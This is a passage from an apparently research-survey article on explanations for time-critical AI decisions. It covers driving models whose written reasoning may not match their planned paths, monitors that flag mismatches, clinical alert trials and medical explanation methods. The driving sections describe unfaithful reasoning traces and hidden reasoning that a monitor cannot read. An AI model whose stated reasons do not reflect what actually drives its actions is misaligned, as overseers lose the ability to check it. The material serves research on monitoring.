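Manalu and colleagues also changed the images. They erased an object that the model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections, and had the model write a new trace and path. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo 1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. None of the new traces described the erased object as still present or relevant, so the text does respond to the scene, but the path didn't always change with the text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 switched from "nudge right" to "nudge left" after the truck was erased, yet its path hardly changed. The researchers don't report how often such mismatches occurred.

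They then checked unedited outputs in which the model's text specified going left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93 percent). Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo-R1 did no better than chance, with matches in 71 of 155 cases (46 percent) and 59 of 121 (49 percent).

A driving model's path can agree with its stated decision while depending little on it. AutoVLA's stated direction was nearly always right, but rewriting its decision moved the path by only 0.2 metres on average.

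The Alpamayo results probably exaggerate the disagreement, because the test checks only whether the path ends to the left or right of where the car was pointing. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right. In one case that Yu and colleagues describe, the path ended 6.6 metres to the right although the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The test is better suited to full turns. AutoVLA's left and right paths on DriveLM ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of them were full turns.

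### Whether the text names the right cause

The text a model writes can influence the path and still describe the street incorrectly. Yu and colleagues examined 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5. They called a text reliable if it matched the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a coherent reason for it. Of the 150 texts, 100 passed, and 43 of the 50 that failed contained a claim that the scene did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was in the next lane.

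The texts were most reliable for routine decisions, with 61 of 75 reliable for lane keeping and 40 of 52 for following another car, compared with 16 of 42 for lane changes and 3 of 8 for yielding. The path carried out the stated manoeuvre for 74 of the 100 reliable texts, so about half of the 150 outputs had both a reliable text and a matching path. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the share could be higher in everyday driving.

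*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which parts of a scene affect a driving decision. At an intersection, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian beside the crossing would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car may be irrelevant. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such differences, including what would change if the light were red.

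Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9 percent of questions correctly, below the 45.8 percent expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its base, scored 70.6 percent. The gap suggests that training for driving damaged an ability the base model had. But the benchmark marks an answer wrong if its software can't parse it, and Alpamayo was trained to write short reasons, not to answer multiple-choice questions. A score below chance probably reflects these problems rather than a complete lack of causal understanding.

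Across 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned path (r = −0.1), but 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Comparing models also can't show whether the text influences the path within any one of them. Chembu and colleagues edited the text in one scene, and contradictory reasons didn't change Alpamayo 1.5's path. The counterfactual study, in which the path did change, is much stronger evidence because it covers 349 events.

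### Checking the text against the path during the drive

Even text that has little influence on the path can help a runtime monitor detect errors. If the model writes "change lane left" but plans to go straight, either the text or the path is wrong. In the reliable set of Yu and colleagues, 7 of the 26 paths that were inconsistent with the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones.

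They built several monitors to detect the mismatch. The simplest translates the text and the path into a fixed list of movements and compares them. The others give the text and the path's coordinates to a language model or similar "judge". The most accurate version also uses a detailed map to find the lane route whose centre has the smallest sum of squared distances from the path. It then gives the judge the car's position relative to that route, so that an ordinary bend doesn't look like a lane change.

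| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 2.1 ms |
| Jev 1.14 with lane data | 23 | 22 | 102 ms |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with lane data | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B with lane data | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with lane data | 21 | 4 | Not reported |

Jev is fast because it returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text. It ran on a remote server, and its 95th-percentile time was 156 milliseconds, not including the time to prepare the lane data. Jev also raised a false alarm on 30 percent of the pairs in which the text and path agreed. At ten plans a second, a car whose text and path always agreed would have about three false alarms every second.

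With Qwen as the judge, requiring two mismatches in a row before an alarm increased the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 percent, but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 percent. Like LSRE's warnings, these alarms suit a gentle response better than an emergency stop.

The car shouldn't wait for the monitor to finish before it acts, because adding Jev's 102 milliseconds to Alpamayo-R1's 99 gives a delay of about 200 milliseconds, at which Weng and Yun's simulated cars almost always failed. The monitor can instead run in parallel and intervene a cycle or two later.

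These results also depend on people first removing the unreliable texts, which nobody can do in a moving car. If the model describes a vehicle ahead that isn't there and plans a path that keeps its distance from it, the text and path agree and the monitor raises no alarm. The check can supplement monitors that observe the road independently, but it can't replace them.

### Training the text to carry the decision

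Foutter and colleagues try to improve the traces themselves. Their model writes a scene description, a justification and a decision before it plans the path. A second network, called Pinocchio, estimates whether five pairs fit together:

- the images and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

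A trace counts as consistent only if all five pairs are consistent. If each pair were consistent 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be consistent only 77 percent of the time. This test is much stricter than NVIDIA's comparison of text and path, and it would catch an invented vehicle at the first pair.

A model trained with Pinocchio's scores as a reward scored 4 percent higher on faithfulness than one trained for agreement between text and action, and 18 percent higher than one trained only to reduce path error. In artificially edited rare scenes, it was 1.6 times as responsive to the edits as a leading existing model. Its driving performance stayed competitive. The faithfulness score still measures consistency, so the 4 and 18 percent gains do not show how much causal dependence increased.

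Pinocchio works during training, so it adds no time in the car. The three-part trace may add some, since 40 extra tokens would take another 70 milliseconds at Alpamayo-R1's speed.

Making the path depend entirely on the text would also be risky, because the plan would not account for a pedestrian the text left out. A third of Alpamayo 1.5's texts were unreliable in the sample above, so letting the images affect the path directly is a useful safeguard, even though it makes the explanation less faithful.

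### Writing less, or only when it matters

The remaining options reduce the time spent on text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 130 methods, includes models that write a trace only in difficult scenes. If Alpamayo-R1 did so for one plan in ten, its average time per plan would fall from 99 to 36 milliseconds. Its slowest plans would still take 99 milliseconds, so the control cycle could not be shorter, but the processor would be free for other work more often. The car would have no trace for a scene that looked easy but turned out to be difficult, which is where a reviewer would want one.

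A shorter trace lowers the limit for every plan. Generating ten tokens would take 17.5 milliseconds and bring the total to about 46 milliseconds. Ten tokens are enough for "yield: pedestrian, right", but not to explain why the car did not swerve. Nobody has shown that NVIDIA's gains would persist with such a short trace, although the result for simple movement labels suggests that some would.

Hidden reasoning replaces the words with lists of numbers inside the model. Tang and colleagues cite OneVL, which took 4.46 seconds per plan with hidden reasoning and 6.58 with written reasoning. Hidden reasoning also scored slightly better on planning (88.8 against 88.3). Both times are far too long for a control cycle, so the timings are useful only as a relative comparison, in which hidden reasoning took about a third less time. A model can also learn from written reasons in training and produce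 none on the road. In either case, there may be no text for a passenger or investigator to read, or for a monitor to compare with the planned path.

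## Emergency response: explanations for people with seconds or minutes to act

In emergency work, the limit on an explanation is usually how much a busy person can take in, rather than computing time. A dispatcher answering an emergency call can easily wait a second for a computer, but can't stop listening to the caller to study a chart. A trauma team treating an injured child has just as little attention to spare.

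### What a clock does to people who get advice

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people chose medicines for sick aliens by following written rules, which required no medical knowledge. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Some had no clock, while others saw a countdown for the whole session and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per patient. The AI recommended a medicine and gave a one-line reason, which named a symptom that led to that medicine. It recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20 percent.

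| | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Time, no clock | Time, clock | Followed poor advice, no clock | Followed poor advice, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 s | 44 s | – | – |
| Advice shown at once | 77% | 74% | 76 s | 41 s | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79% | 76% | 79 s | 55 s | 36% | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice immediately were the fastest and scored about as well as those who answered before seeing it. They also followed poor advice much more often than people without time pressure. Poor advice included recommendations of the inferior medicine, which earned half a point, so following it sometimes lowered scores only slightly. In an exploratory analysis, though, answering first helped the participants who relied most on the AI, raising their score on hard questions under time pressure from 55 to 70 percent.

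An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated timed and untimed periods. Time pressure did not significantly increase acceptance of poor advice, possibly because people carried habits formed under time pressure into the untimed periods. Both experiments gave a reason with every piece of advice, so neither shows what effect the reasons had.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested advice given without an explanation. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After deciding whether the faces belonged to the same person, participants saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3 percent of the time. They changed their answer in 17.7 percent of cases after a two-second look and in 14.8 percent after ten seconds. The advice helped most after the shortest look, but final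 accuracy stayed below 80 percent in every condition, so participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer from the system. Time pressure did not significantly increase acceptance of the system's errors, but each condition included only two errors, which is too few to rule out an effect.

Wrong AI advice can mislead specialists too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but experts abandoned correct first judgements after wrong advice at a rate of about 7 percent. These errors were larger under time pressure, because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's estimate, but they were no more frequent. Experienced experts relied on the AI less.

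The timing of the advice probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments that seem to conflict. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and extra time helped them move away from wrong predictions. In the other, people answered before seeing the advice, and extra time made them more willing to accept it. People in a hurry stayed close to whichever came first, the AI's prediction or their own answer. Advice shown first can therefore spread the AI's errors, while advice shown after people have answered may have no effect even when it is right.

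### Advice that arrives after the decision

Mastrianni and colleagues then ran their own experiment with surgeons, physicians and other trauma staff. Each of the 35 participants listened to 12 simulated cases based on real injured children and had to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The spoken report for each case lasted about a minute and a half, and the time limit was 30 seconds longer.

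In some cases the participants had no AI support. In others, a display listed the findings as the report mentioned them, highlighted abnormal ones and used colour to show changes in vital signs. In a third set, the display also gave a risk level and a recommendation at the end of the report. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

Participants made about 56 percent of their decisions correctly without AI and 64 to 68 percent with the full display, a significant improvement that took no extra time. Showing only the findings did not significantly improve accuracy over having no AI, but the difference between the two displays was not significant either. The findings-only display is close to an explanation without an alert, so its result is some evidence that reasons alone help little. No group saw a recommendation without the findings, so the study did not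 measure what the reasons add to the advice.

In 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. Participants who saw a recommendation, right or wrong, switched their answer to match it only 17 times, and 15 of those switches were correct. The recommendation may also explain only part of the improvement. Answers that participants settled on during the report were right 64 percent of the time with the full display and 55 percent with the findings alone, although the two displays were identical until the report ended. Some of this gap is an artefact, because wrong answers that participants later corrected are not counted among these early answers.

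A designer can address this by showing findings as they arrive and adding the recommendation as soon as the data can support it. A recommendation shown earlier would rest on less information and be more likely to be wrong. The software can also check whether the team has already acted. If the recommendation agrees with what the team is doing, there is no reason to interrupt. If it conflicts, the display should first show the conflict and the finding behind the recommendation.

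### Recognising cardiac arrest during an emergency call

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's description and talk the caller through chest compressions. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, dispatchers miss up to 25 percent of cardiac arrests during the first call.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a cardiac arrest alert for emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen. Every second during a call, software recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous warning appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore it or send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board. The tool did not explain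 its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out.

Over 16 months, a computer randomly determined whether dispatchers would see each alert. The main analysis covered the 654 eligible calls in which the software detected a possible cardiac arrest and a national register later confirmed it.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 93.1% | 90.5% |
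| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Delay between the software's detection and the dispatcher's | 20 s | 22 s |

The differences in recognition and CPR instructions were not statistically significant, and the last row suggests that dispatchers acted much as they would have without the alert. However, the trial could not have shown a large benefit, because dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5 percent of these arrests. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect a gain of about ten percentage points. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true effect between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7.

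The software itself was better than the dispatchers at finding arrests. Across all 169,049 calls it processed, it detected 85.0 percent of them, compared with 77.5 percent for dispatchers. Its weakness was false alerts, which made up 82 percent of the alerts in the group that saw them. A high share of false alerts is hard to avoid when the condition is rare. The share of alerts that are correct is

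s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where s is the share of arrests the software detects, f the share of other calls it wrongly flags, and p the share of calls that involve an arrest. In Copenhagen, s was 0.85, f was 0.026 and p was 0.0066, so only 18 percent of alerts were correct. Cutting f in half would raise this to just 30 percent.

People who see many false alarms tend to stop responding to alarms, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. Dispatchers in the trial saw only about five of these alerts a day across the whole centre, so interruptions were probably too few to be the main problem. But after a few weeks, any dispatcher could have learned that most alerts were wrong.

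Dispatchers may still have been wrong to ignore the alerts. If they had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, a rise of 2.7 percent. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. In hindsight, Blomberg and colleagues thought dispatchers should have had more training with the tool, and that training could include this calculation.

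A short reason might also help a dispatcher tell true alerts from false ones. The software could show the phrase that raised the probability most, such as "making a snoring noise", and a question to ask next, such as "Is the chest rising normally?" At four words a second, both take about two seconds to read, while the software detected arrests some 20 seconds before the dispatchers did. The question matters more than the phrase, because the caller's answer adds new evidence. Blomberg and colleagues' trial does not show whether dispatchers would respond differently to such an alert.

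### Alerting a stroke team to a blocked vessel

Many strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain. If the artery is large, doctors can often remove the clot with a thin tube inserted through another artery. This procedure, called *thrombectomy*, works better the sooner it starts. Detection software analyses the patient's scan as soon as the scan is ready and alerts the stroke team's phones if it finds signs of a blocked large artery.

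The best evidence is a cluster randomised trial, which randomises groups instead of individual patients. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports that in 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the software cut the time until the procedure began by 11 minutes.

Before-and-after studies also found faster treatment. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a 2026 review, summarises one with 262 patients. After a hospital network introduced software from the company Viz.ai, the time from a patient's arrival at the main hospital to the start of the procedure fell by 15 minutes, and transfers from smaller hospitals were 37 minutes faster. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 84 patients from before the software arrived with 138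 from after, and also found that treatment started sooner. One of the researchers works for Viz.ai, and the study ran from 2018 to 2022, when hospitals changed in many other ways, so the randomised trial deserves more weight.

An alert helped here but not in Copenhagen, perhaps because stroke care involves several teams. The trial report lists two causes of delay: doctors have to recognise a possible blockage among many patients, and the teams then have to coordinate. A phone alert that reaches everyone at once can speed up coordination even if a radiologist would have found the blockage just as quickly. The Copenhagen dispatcher was already on the call and had nobody to wait for. Stroke doctors can also check an alert by opening the scan, which gives them better grounds for a decision than a list of factors would.

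The natural explanation is therefore a mark on the scan at the suspected blockage. It has to be precise, because a large brain artery is only a few millimetres wide. A Grad-CAM heatmap is too coarse, since it could show the correct side of the brain but not the correct vessel. Software that outputs the blockage's location directly is a better choice. The whole scan should also be available, since the mark may draw attention away from a problem elsewhere.

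The treatment-time studies measured the effect of the whole alert system, not the separate effect of marking a vessel on the scan. Accuracy studies test how well the software finds blockages, but they also don't test whether a marked vessel helps a doctor confirm or reject a blockage faster. *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow* (Temmen, Becks and colleagues, 2023) compared software with five radiologists on scans from 100 patients. *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* (Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues, 2022) compared software with neuroradiologists across a large network.

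### Turning a sepsis chart into three lines

A sepsis warning system reads the patient's record and updates a risk score as new measurements arrive. Staff may see only the score, or the score with the readings that contributed most to it. If the model consists of decision trees, the system can compute exact Shapley values for every alert. The difficulty is deciding how many of these values to show a nurse who has several other patients.

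In this invented example, the average patient has a 6 percent risk of sepsis and the model gives this one 41 percent. The chart divides the 35-point difference among ten factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Lactate 3.1, up from 1.6 (a blood test that often rises in severe illness) | +12 |
| Heart rate 118 | +8 |
| Breathing rate 24 | +7 |
| Doctor has ordered a blood culture (a test for bacteria) | +6 |
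| Temperature 38.6°C | +5 |
| White blood cell count 14 | +4 |
| Age 71 | +3 |
| Blood pressure normal | −5 |
| Kidney test normal | −3 |
| Blood oxygen normal | −2 |

A program that keeps the three largest factors would produce this:

- Sepsis risk 41% (average patient 6%)
- Lactate 3.1, up from 1.6
- Heart rate 118, breathing rate 24

The nurse can read this explanation in a few seconds and recheck two of the readings at the bedside. But the three factors account for only 27 of the 45 points that raise the score, and the explanation leaves out all 10 points that lower it. The nurse sees only the case for sepsis, although the patient's blood pressure, kidney test and oxygen level are normal.

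The blood culture is a more serious omission. Doctors usually order one because they suspect an infection, so the model's alert partly reflects that suspicion. If they then read the alert as independent confirmation, they count the same evidence twice.

The order of the reasons also depends on how the program groups them. Lactate comes first when the program lists each reason separately, but heart rate and breathing rate move ahead of it when the program combines them as "vital signs", with a total of 15 points. Neither version is wrong, but nurses may check different things depending on which one they see.

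Even the full chart can't show information the model never received. After large doses of a common inhaled drug, a patient having a severe asthma attack can have the same lactate, heart rate and breathing rate. If the model has no record of the drug, the explanation won't reveal the mistake, whichever factors it shows.

A better three-line version uses its space differently:

- Sepsis risk 41%, partly because a doctor has ordered a blood culture
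- For: lactate 3.1, up from 1.6; heart rate 118; breathing rate 24
- Against: normal blood pressure, kidney test and blood oxygen

The rest of the chart takes longer to read and can stay one click away. Mastrianni and colleagues' interviews support parts of this design. The emergency physicians they interviewed wanted a sparse display that made abnormal readings and changes over time stand out.

The value of such reasons depends mostly on the false alerts. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the system catches 16 of them but also flags 98 of the others. Six out of seven alerts are then false. At two minutes each, staff spend over three hours checking the false alerts. A short reason that let them dismiss each one in 30 seconds would save almost two and a half hours. But staff who decide that quickly could also dismiss an alert for a patient who does have sepsis, and one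 resulting death could outweigh all the time saved.

A hospital that introduces a sepsis alert often introduces new training and a treatment protocol with it. If deaths then fall, the result is evidence that the combination works, but it doesn't show how much the short reasons given with the alert contributed. To learn that, the hospital would have to compare two versions of the alert that are identical except that only one gives reasons.

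### Mapping building damage after a disaster

After an earthquake or hurricane, software can compare satellite or aerial images from before and after the disaster and grade each building from undamaged to destroyed. People use the resulting map to decide where to send rescue teams. They have minutes or hours to decide, but a map may cover thousands of buildings, so they again have a few seconds for each one.

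For a single building, the most useful explanation is the pair of images with the building outlined, with the date and time of the newer one. A user can see in a few seconds whether the roof has gone. A heatmap over the roof adds little, and it can't reveal damage that the camera missed. If the ground floor of a block of flats collapses, the roof may come down almost intact and look undamaged from above. The display should therefore make clear that a low grade means "no damage visible from above".

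For a whole district, checking a random sample is better than reading explanations. Suppose the map marks 60 of 400 buildings as destroyed. A user checks a random 20 of these and confirms 15, then checks a random 34 of the other 340 and finds 2 destroyed. The best estimate is 60 × 15/20 = 45 destroyed buildings among those marked and 340 × 2/34 = 20 among the rest. The total of 65 is close to the map's 60, but almost a third of the destroyed buildings are ones the map shows as standing. At ten seconds per pair of images, the check takes nine minutes. The figure of 20 is very uncertain because the user found only two destroyed buildings in the second group, but it justifies a closer look before teams skip those streets.

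This kind of check finds errors that explanations of individual buildings would miss, because nobody asks for an explanation of a building that the map shows as undamaged.

### Choosing a short format

The four formats in these examples suit different decisions:

| Format | When it works best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare alert | The response is fixed and a false alarm costs little | Any means of telling true alerts from false ones |
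| Alert with confidence | Staff have to rank many cases | What to check next |
| Two or three leading factors | Staff can recheck the readings quickly | Evidence against the alert, and the smaller factors |
| Marked image region | The user can inspect the image | Anything outside the mark |

A confidence figure is useful only if it matches reality, so that about 41 of every 100 patients with a score of 41 percent have sepsis. Staff also need to know what to do at each level. When Mastrianni and colleagues showed physicians a design with risk levels, one said that "medium risk" would leave them wondering whether the system recommended the treatment. In the survey that preceded the design, 17 of 19 physicians wanted a recommended action, 15 wanted the probability, 15 wanted the patient information behind it, and only 3 wanted details of the model's accuracy.

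How a display presents the factors affects how long people spend on them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether students would drop out of university. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Compared with a suggestion that had no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long when colours highlighted the important entries in the data table, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text, although all three formats contained the same kind of information. For emergency work, this is a reason to colour the abnormal values on a chart that staff are already reading rather than add a paragraph beside it. The participants were lay people with no deadline, so the ratios may differ on a ward.

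Most participants did not read the explanations closely. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87 percent of the people who received it did not follow it. The AI had agreed with their choice in that case, and people generally spent about half as long on an explanation when the AI agreed with them. A display can therefore keep the reason short when the alert matches what staff are already doing and make it prominent when it doesn't.

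A reason can also make a wrong alert more convincing. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that explanations using rules or examples often increased people's reliance on AI predictions, including incorrect ones. In the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on correct predictions than on incorrect ones, especially when they saw no explanation. That result comes from an exploratory analysis, and overall accuracy did not differ between the groups. Still, designers can't assume that adding a reason to an alert is harmless. A reason that staff can check, such as a heart rate, is safer than a fluent sentence they can't check.

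### Testing the reason separately from the alert

A trial that separates the effect of an alert from the effect of its explanation needs at least three groups: no alert, an alert alone, and the same alert with a reason. The trial should include wrong alerts and measure both how often people accept them and how quickly people respond to correct ones.

Such a trial would need to be very large if it used real emergencies. Suppose giving a reason raised recognition of cardiac arrest from 90.5 to 93.1 percent, the same difference that appeared in Copenhagen. Each group would need about 1,740 confirmed arrests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The Copenhagen trial collected 654 in total over 16 months, so comparing just two groups would take about seven years in one city.

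Simulated cases are more practical. A dispatch centre can replay recorded calls to its own dispatchers under time pressure, with a realistic share of false alerts, and vary only the reason given for each alert. Each dispatcher can handle dozens of calls, including many more cardiac arrests than in a normal week. The results would still need confirmation in service, since a dispatcher who knows that many of the calls are arrests will listen for them. But if a reason slows dispatchers down or makes them accept more false alerts in simulation, the centre can drop it before using it on real calls.

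## Detailed explanation methods for medical diagnosis

A routine scan usually waits in a queue before a radiologist opens it, and the hospital's software can use that time to prepare an explanation. It can therefore use methods that are far too slow for use in a moving car. The choice of method depends mainly on what the radiologist wants to know: where in the scan the evidence is, which findings led to the result, which earlier cases look similar, or what would have changed the result.

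### Computing the explanation before anyone opens the case

Suppose a method runs the nodule model on 2,000 copies of a scan, each with different parts hidden, and each run takes 10 milliseconds. These figures are illustrative, although *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) uses 2,000 copies for a method of this kind. The explanation takes 20 seconds, or 200 control cycles of a car. If the software starts when the scan arrives, it can finish before the radiologist opens the case.

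At 300 scans a day, the explanations need 100 minutes of processor time, about 7 percent of one processor's day. But if 30 scans arrive together, the last explanation is ready after ten minutes, so the software should start with the cases the radiologist will open first. Urgent scans can't wait in this queue, so they need a short format, such as the marked vessel in a stroke alert.

### Where on the scan

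A *masking map* shows which parts of the image raise the model's output. One common method, RISE, hides random parts of the scan in each copy and records the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the score of region i as

φᵢ = (1/N) × Σ f(copy n) × zᵢ(n) / p

where N is the number of copies, f is the model's output, zᵢ(n) is 1 if copy n shows the region and 0 if it hides it, and p is the chance that a copy shows it. With p = 0.5 and 2,000 copies, the score is roughly the average output over the 1,000 copies that show the region. If that average is 0.62 for the region with the nodule and 0.41 everywhere else, the nodule stands out on the map.

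The map varies with the random masks. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather models, compared maps made from separate sets of masks. Their average correlation was 0.06 with 32 masks and rose to 0.68 with 1,024. The test covered nine cases and no medical images, but it suggests that even 2,000 masks may not give a fully stable map. Hiding tissue also creates images unlike any real scan, so the model may respond to the holes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists unrealistic masks among the method's limits and describes RISE as a research-level method because it needs so much computation.

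Computing exact Shapley values for a few large regions avoids the random masks. *SHAP-XRT* (2022) does this for a model that detects malaria parasites, dividing each blood-cell image into four quadrants, which takes 16 passes through the model. Twelve zones of a chest scan would need 4,096 passes, or 41 seconds at 10 milliseconds each, which is fast enough for a reviewed diagnosis. But the values can mislead when the evidence appears twice. If either of two infected quadrants is enough for a positive result, each gets a score of 0.5, although the model would be just as certain with only one of them.

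Smaller regions cause a different problem. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), SHAP maps for brain tumours spread over the whole brain because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Grouping related pixels before computing the SHAP scores moved the map onto the tumour.

Neither method changes the model, so its accuracy stays the same, but the heatmap may not make sense to a doctor. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence-based model* reports that an expert completely disagreed with an ovarian ultrasound system's heatmap for 28.3 percent of patients in the internal test.

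### Which named findings

A map can point to the nodule without showing what about it suggests cancer. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates the probability of each of several named findings, then calculates the diagnosis from those probabilities alone. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) presents one for lung nodules that uses seven findings, including a round shape, a well-defined margin and *spiculation* (spikes radiating from the edge).

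Each finding has a weight. Ma and Gilhuijs start training from the weight

w = ln(odds of cancer with the finding) − ln(odds of cancer without it)

Suppose 80 percent of spiculated nodules are malignant and 40 percent of the others are. The odds of malignancy are 4 and 0.67, and the weight w is the natural log of their ratio, 1.79. If the model is 90 percent sure that a nodule is spiculated, that finding adds 0.9 × 1.79 = 1.6 to the cancer score. The radiologist can see this calculation and check the finding against the scan.

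Studies usually report results for these models as an *AUC*, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Trained with radiologists' labels of the findings for only 10 percent of patients, the nodule model had an AUC of 0.764 for the diagnosis. Ma and Gilhuijs describe this as close to the AUC of a model with the same image network but no explanations. The nodule model's average AUC for the findings was only 0.642.

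The main weakness of concept bottlenecks is that they can predict a diagnosis well while recognising the findings poorly. For breast masses, a standard version averaged 0.819 for the diagnosis and 0.585 for the findings when at most 20 percent of patients had labels. A model can't reach 0.819 through findings it barely recognises, so the finding scores must have carried other information about the image, and "spiculated" no longer meant what a radiologist means by it. The low average for findings is less surprising because it includes models trained with no labels for them. Even so, a hospital that looked only at diagnostic accuracy would miss the problem.

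A radiologist can also correct a wrong finding and let the model recalculate. When Ma and Gilhuijs replaced every wrong finding with the correct one, the AUC rose from 0.764 to 0.903 for nodules, but only from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses. The nodule gain probably overstates the practical benefit, because both the findings and the cancer labels came from radiologists' ratings, and because the experiment assumed that someone knew which findings were wrong. According to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025), such corrections don't consistently help on images from new settings.

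Labels from radiologists are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to define the findings. *AnyBottle* (2026) trains its bottleneck to imitate an existing model and has an automated agent name the concepts. The paper warns that if the original model relies on a misleading cue, a faithful imitation may reproduce that cue without exposing it. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead link each concept to a place on the image. A radiologist can then check that "spiculated" refers to the nodule's edge. Fang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of standard concept bottlenecks.

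### Which earlier cases it resembles

Prototype models such as ProtoPNet classify an image by its similarity to learned examples. IAIA-BL applies this idea to breast masses. It compares the edge of a mass with prototypes from its training images, scores the edge as smooth, indistinct or spiculated, and combines the scores into a cancer risk. Radiologists outlined the important pixels in 15 training lesions, which trained the model to use the lesion rather than the tissue around it.

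*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) found no loss of accuracy in classifying edges compared with an unexplained model. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) then tested the interpretable model on images from Emory University and the software company iCAD. The table also shows how much of each model's strongest response fell within the marked region around the lesion, measured using Grad-CAM for the unexplained model.

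| Images | Edge AUC, IAIA-BL | Edge AUC, unexplained model | Response within region, IAIA-BL | Response within region, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke (original hospital) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 94% | 64% |
| Emory | 0.63 | 0.68 | 100% | 72% |
| iCAD | 0.70 | 0.72 | 92% | 16% |

The prototype model did about as well as the unexplained one on all three sets, with differences well within the statistical uncertainty. Both did much worse on data from outside Duke. IAIA-BL kept responding to the lesion even where it classified its edge poorly, so a radiologist can't take a correctly highlighted area as a sign that the answer is right.

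The similarities can also mislead. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet may treat two image patches as similar when a person sees no resemblance, because it compares internal codes rather than the visible images. Both deliberately crafted noise and ordinary JPEG compression could change the matches. A hospital whose images are compressed differently from the training images should therefore test whether this changes which prototypes a scan matches.

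Software can also search the hospital's archive for past scans that the model encodes similarly to the current one. This method works with existing models and lets the radiologist see how those cases turned out. But the model doesn't use these cases to make its prediction, so they provide context without explaining why it made that prediction.

### What would change the result

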